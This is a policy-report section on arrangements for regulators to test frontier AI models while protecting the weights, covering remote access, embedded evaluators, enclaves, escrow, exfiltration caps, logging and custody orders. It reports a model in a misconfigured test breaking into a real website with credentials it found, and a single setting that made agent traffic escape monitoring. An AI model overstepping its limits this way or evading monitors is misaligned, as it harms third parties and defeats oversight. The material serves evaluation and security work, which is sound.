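Once an authority knows how much access it needs, it must decide where the testing takes place and who holds the weights during it. The six arrangements below are ordered roughly from least to most exposed, although an enclave's position depends on whose building it is in.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Whom the parties have to trust | How it usually fails |
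|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing | Developer's servers | The developer to connect the right model, the testers to guard their logins | Stolen login or substituted model |
| Supervised room | Developer's servers | The developer to run the room fairly, the visitors to keep secrets | Obstruction, or a gap between what visitors see and what customers use |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer's servers | The evaluators, for months | Evaluators learn too much, or too little |
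| Secure enclave | Protected processor in either side's building | The chipmaker and anyone who can touch the machine | Physical attack |
| Escrow | Independent holder's storage | The holder and whoever has the key | Outdated deposit or theft |
| Government facility | Authority's machines | The authority, its contractors and its successors | Theft or use for another purpose |

### Remote testing

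In remote testing, the authority's experts log in to the developer's servers from their own offices and send prompts, training examples or programs. The UK AI Security Institute has tested many models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. That year the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

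Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, the company's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work there. Developers can also control what testers publish. The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information it disclosed. A regulator could not give developers that control over its own findings.

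Remote testing works better when a legal power backs it. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, a decision can set a minimum speed and volume for the connection, so a developer cannot stall an evaluation by responding slowly. Remote testing is also easy to repeat as the model changes, whereas a copy held by an authority would miss later updates. For the UK institute (AISI), reasons to test again include a large update, a new tool connected to the model, or an outside discovery about how to get more from it.

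The main security weakness is the login. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, warn that leaked keys can stay valid for months and are most dangerous when they give white-box access. An authority can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire daily and work only from registered machines. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, proposes shared tiers of access and security controls, so that testers and developers would not each have to create their own.

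A tester can also misconfigure its own systems. OpenAI describes an exercise at Irregular, an outside testing company, in which models had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error left it available. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real one and used credentials it found. An authority that remotely tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks should have someone else check that its test network is closed off from the internet.

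### A supervised room

Some tests expose too much to run over the internet, so the inspectors travel to the developer. Bank supervisors do this routinely. Charnock and colleagues note that a bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable room, workstations and read-only access to relevant systems. Read-only access is enough to inspect a loan book, but inspectors who want to fine-tune a model need a separate copy they can modify on the developer's machines, and the computers to train it. Their own software also has to work on site, which was one of the disputes over OpenAI's inspection room in San Francisco.

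Britain had a permanent version of such a room for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, near Oxford, in 2010. Huawei owned it, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by a senior government cybersecurity official supervised the centre and published yearly reports.

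The staff could read Huawei's source code, and they found many defects in it. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

The centre had more trouble proving that it was reading the right code. Telecommunications companies install a program built from source code, so an inspector has to rebuild the program from the inspected code and compare it with the installed one. Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled that the centre could not do this reliably. Partly for this reason, the board said in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment.

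In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered companies to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was an American sanction that cut Huawei off from its usual chips, which would have left the centre checking unfamiliar components. The centre had given Britain detailed knowledge of Huawei's engineering while the company kept custody of its code. But a decade of access could not compensate for the fact that nobody could trace the product back to that code.

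### Matching the inspected weights to those in use

This problem is easier to solve for model weights, because a developer can copy a finished weights file to its servers without rebuilding it. Inspectors can compare the files' hashes to check that they match. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using SHA-256, a common hash function.

The developer should hand over the hash before the inspection starts, so that it cannot swap the file afterwards. Inspectors, not the developer, should choose which public-facing servers to check. If one server in ten ran a different model, a random check of 30 servers would find none of them only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30).

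A matching hash proves that the files are identical, but not that the server is running the approved file, since it could have loaded a different one into memory. The hash also does not cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model.

Copies of the same model can also have different hashes. To save money, developers often store the weights at lower precision for customers or split them across many chips, and either step changes the file. Inspectors would need to see the conversion program, run it on the tested weights and compare the output with the files on the public servers. This is a smaller version of Huawei's build problem, so an order should require the developer to keep the conversion repeatable. Lower precision can also alter a model's behaviour slightly, so a few important tests are worth repeating on the converted version.

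### Evaluators who work inside the company

Inspectors given only a room with a terminal can examine the model but not the organisation that runs it. In embedded evaluation, outsiders work at the company for weeks or months. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified, independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

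In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably not check it. The weights would not have revealed this flaw, and according to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought it would have been far from obvious to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

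A second visit was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. They stayed six days instead of the planned two, but could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

In September the heads of both companies promised employee-like access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it. The company argued that outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety itself without helping malicious actors or competitors.

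OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, supplies their devices and decides whether they may see additional material. It can also request redactions, and the public report may not include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's safety committee receives the full report.

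Transluce itself does not consider this employee-like access. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agreed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

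Three proposals from September 2026 would go further. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of "highly privileged employees", with exceptions for customers' data. It also calls for protection from retaliation and a time limit on redactions. Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research group GovAI, want evaluators to be embedded continuously, publish at least every three months and be given a reason whenever the developer refuses a request. They point to American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident federal inspectors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases the evaluations on the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove.

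Apollo's approach would be the easiest to turn into a legal order. If the developer claims that its monitors catch 95 per cent of harmful actions, for example, the authority can list the systems and records it needs to check that figure, and a judge can see why it needs them. The Forum's condition is harder to reconcile with security, because the most privileged employees may be able to export the weights. Evaluators rarely need to export weights, so an agreement could let them run, examine and retrain any relevant model while blocking exports for their accounts. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that strict limits on taking copies away can justify generous access.

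Evaluators' notes on a frontier model are a security risk because a court could order their disclosure. After a breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order. They also suggest keeping the notes in escrow. Escrow would be better than leaving the notes with the developer, who could then control the evidence for an unfavourable report.

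The EU's AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its call, the Commission asks who should qualify as an evaluator, what access evaluators need, how long they should stay and on what grounds a developer may redact their reports. The announced topics do not include protecting weights or evaluators' devices, but the list is open, so participants could add them. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers. Developers would find it harder to limit access to a list of approved employees if these teams included officials with legal powers.

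The AI Office has also been working on a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. When the Commission appoints an expert under the 2026 regulation, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators who know a developer's systems best because they have been embedded there may therefore have the most trouble qualifying to inspect those systems for the Commission.

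### Secure enclaves

When the authority's test questions are secret too, a secure enclave could let both sides run a test together without showing each other what they have. It takes five steps:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into every processor.
2. When the test program starts, the processor computes a hash of it.
3. Each side sends the processor a random number. The processor signs the number together with the hash, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
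4. Each side checks the signature with the chipmaker's published keys, and checks that the hash belongs to the program they both approved.
5. The developer then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the authority sends the key to its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Steps 2 to 4 are called attestation. If the approved program also hashes the weights while loading them and includes the hash in the signed message, the authority can check that the enclave loaded the same weights as those in the file on the disk.

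Attestation cannot show that the approved program is free of bugs or hidden ways to send data out, so both sides have to read the code first. It also covers only the enclave that signed the message, while customers may be using other machines. Apple has dealt with a similar problem in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. Since 2024, the phones have sent data to one of these servers only if it can attest that it is running software Apple has published for inspection. An AI developer could add the hash of its weights to such a system, so that customers' devices would keep checking for the inspected model after the inspection ended.

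The hardware is not yet secure enough for either side to rely on it alone. OpenAI has called confidential computing on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, "nascent", and warned that the versions on ordinary processors have had vulnerabilities. In October 2025 researchers published the TEE.fail attack. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a computer's memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could forge attestations, including some for Nvidia's AI chips.

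Attacks of this kind require physical access to the machine, so which side is at risk depends on where the enclave is kept. A dishonest employee could try to steal the weights if it is in the authority's building, while the company could try to forge the attestation or read the questions if it is in the developer's. Both kinds of attack would be harder in a neutral data centre where each side has its own seals on the machine and cameras in the room.

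The non-profit OpenMined ran a test of this kind with Anthropic and the UK institute, using an old public model and public questions in place of the real ones. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but a frontier model needs many processors, and every connection between them has to be encrypted too.

### An independent holder

In escrow, an independent company holds a deposit and releases it only if an event specified in advance occurs. Software buyers have used escrow for decades in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For model weights, the likely triggers would be the developer's collapse or a court's finding that the developer had destroyed evidence.

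The holder does not need to be able to read the deposit. The developer can encrypt the weights before handing them over and leave the key with somebody else, so a thief would have to steal from both. However, nobody can tell by looking at an encrypted deposit whether it is complete and up to date. Before the developer encrypts the files, an expert should therefore load the model on the developer's premises, run a few prompts and record the files' hash. The deposit should also include the software and settings needed to run the model, because the authority might not be able to use the weights without them.

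US officials feared that TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, could pass on Americans' data or manipulate what they watched. From 2022 TikTok routed its American users' traffic to the cloud company Oracle. It also proposed that Oracle inspect the app's source code, build the app from it and deliver the result to the app stores. Having the inspector build the app would have avoided Huawei's difficulty. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

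The government rejected the plan as inadequate. It told a court in 2024 that TikTok's code had two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. Officials also doubted that they could detect every breach of the agreement. Congress had by then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

A year later a joint venture took over much of the American business. Oracle owns 15 per cent of the venture and hosts the recommendation algorithm, which the venture is retraining on American data. Oracle's financial interest gives it good reason to prevent theft of the model but less reason to report that the model behaves badly. An authority appointing a custodian for weights should choose one with no stake in the developer or its competitors, which rules out most of the large cloud companies.

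### A copy in a government facility

Some government buildings can protect a copy better than an ordinary office. In American facilities for the most sensitive intelligence, visitors give up their phones and staff escort anyone without a clearance. An isolated network has no connection through which an outsider could reach the weights, and the drives used to bring the model in can stay inside.

Governments already run commercial models in secure facilities, as customers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose to do this and negotiated the terms. A developer forced to hand over its model would have less say over who used it and might not be allowed into the room where it ran.

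Keeping a working frontier model on an isolated network can help prevent theft, but it doesn't prevent the government that holds the model from using it for other purposes. That government may use it to plan its own cyberattacks, for example, and a later government may interpret the original purpose more loosely.

### How much data may leave

Wherever the weights are, a thief has to get them out, and they are large compared with most test results. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes:

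8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

If a connection allows only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model takes 100 days, which leaves time to notice the theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The cap has to apply to all connections combined, since a thief could use ten separately capped connections to copy the model in ten days. A thief could also halve the time by storing each number in half the space.

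Ordinary test results fit easily under such a cap. Ten million tokens of plain text, at about four bytes each, come to 40 megabytes. But an evaluator may want the model's full probabilities at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each probability, the sum is:

10,000,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

The results are twice the size of the model, and exporting them under the cap would take 200 days. Raising the cap to let them out would let the weights out too. Evaluators therefore have to analyse detailed outputs inside and take away only the findings, such as an error rate or a chart. If they need some of the probabilities, those for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, at six bytes each, total only 1.2 gigabytes. Even this could help someone reconstruct part of the model's last layer.

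Research centres that hold medical records already work this way. Researchers analyse the records inside, and staff check each result before it leaves. For a model, the checker should be independent of the developer, who might otherwise withhold embarrassing results by calling them security risks. A cap on how much information leaves would not protect small secrets, because a description of a new training method may fit on one page.

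### Who keeps the logs

A regulator has good reasons to hide its tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass or prepare an explanation before the findings arrive. That is why the 2026 EU regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off. But security staff use logs to detect theft. Without them, they might not notice that an evaluator had copied the weights or that a criminal was using the evaluator's login.

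Both sides can get most of what they want by separating content logs, which record the prompts, programs and answers, from traffic logs, which record who connected, when, from which machine and how many bytes left. The regulator mainly wants to keep the content logs private, and bulk theft shows up in the traffic logs.

| Who keeps the logs | Can the developer see the tests? | Would someone notice a theft in time? |
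|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps everything | Yes | Probably |
| Nobody | No | Probably not |
| The authority keeps everything | No | Only if it monitors its own staff well |
| A third party keeps everything | No, unless the third party tells | Yes, if it watches around the clock |
| The developer keeps traffic logs, a third party keeps contents | Only their timing and size | Probably, if the theft is large |

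The last arrangement is usually the best. The developer's security team can cut the connection when the byte count jumps, without knowing what the evaluators asked. The third party stores the contents in encrypted form and opens them if there is an alarm or a dispute over the findings. It should also hash each day's logs and send the hash to both sides, so that nobody can later alter the record without detection.

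Timing and size can still reveal what the evaluators are doing. For example, thousands of short prompts followed by hours of heavy computation probably mean that they have started fine-tuning. They can hide the pattern by sending dummy prompts, which takes some extra computing time. Alternatively, the developer could receive the contents only after the evaluation ends. This would help it investigate a leak but not stop one, and it would reveal the tests before the next evaluation.

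The regulation covers any log that "could track or record" the Commission's access, which could include traffic logs. However, the Commission can disable only the logs it has to, and a byte counter is unlikely to compromise an evaluation. A developer should make that argument before the decision is final and offer to pay for the third party.

### Terms for a copy that has to leave

If an authority can show that none of these arrangements would let it answer its question, the order to hand over a copy should state the conditions for holding it. General duties of confidentiality are too vague for something that nobody can take back.

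The order should begin by stating its purpose as an experiment, such as "to measure whether model X, after retraining, can find flaws in power station software." The custodian may run that experiment but do nothing else with the model, which rules out using it for the government's own work. The order should set an end date and require a new decision for any further purpose or recipient.

The order should name the people who may use the weights. The EU regulation's confidentiality ring, whose members the Commission knows by name in advance, is a useful template, although it was designed for documents. For weights, the order should add background checks, a ban on working alone and a waiting period before anyone with access joins a competitor. The developer could also make tiny changes to the numbers in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. A careful thief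 could obscure this mark by adding small random changes.

The order should require the site receiving the weights to have security at least as strong as the developer's, measured on a scale such as RAND's. An outside team should test the site's security before the weights arrive.

The weights should be encrypted in transit and in storage, and nobody should hold the whole key. Adi Shamir's 1979 method divides a key into shares so that any chosen number of them can restore it, while fewer reveal nothing. If the developer, the authority and an independent holder each had one of three shares, any two could open the file, so the authority and the holder could still act if the developer disappeared. While the developer is still in business, the order could require all three. Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once the holders combine their shares to run the model,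 the machine it runs on needs other safeguards.

The custodian should notify the developer and the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a breach, and should attach the relevant logs. The SEC took about a year to realise that thieves might have profited from a vulnerability in its filing system. With prompt notice, a developer could use that time to warn the people a stolen model might harm.

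Liability is the hardest term to negotiate. The EU has to compensate people for damage its institutions cause, but a claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and being hacked may not qualify. American law broadly protects federal agencies from liability for their policy choices, which may include decisions about security budgets. An order or a side agreement can settle in advance who pays, up to what sum, and who decides. If the custodian is a private laboratory, the cap should be a sum that it or its insurer could pay. No likely figure would cover the loss of a frontier model, but even a modest one would give the custodian's managers a reason to ask whether they need the copy.

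Destruction comes last. Witnesses can confirm that a device was destroyed, but not that no other copies exist. In July 2013, editors at the Guardian newspaper used drills and angle grinders to destroy computers holding Edward Snowden's files while two British intelligence officials watched. The newspaper still had copies in other countries and had told the government so.

A register of every copy of the weights is more reliable if the custodian starts it on the first day and records each machine that holds them. The developer or an independent auditor should check the register during custody. If every stored copy was encrypted, destroying all the shares of the key makes all the copies unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. Drives that held the weights in readable form should be physically destroyed in front of a witness from the developer. Afterwards, the named people should swear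 that they kept nothing, and the auditor should compare the traffic logs with the register to check for terabyte-scale transfers to a machine not on the register.
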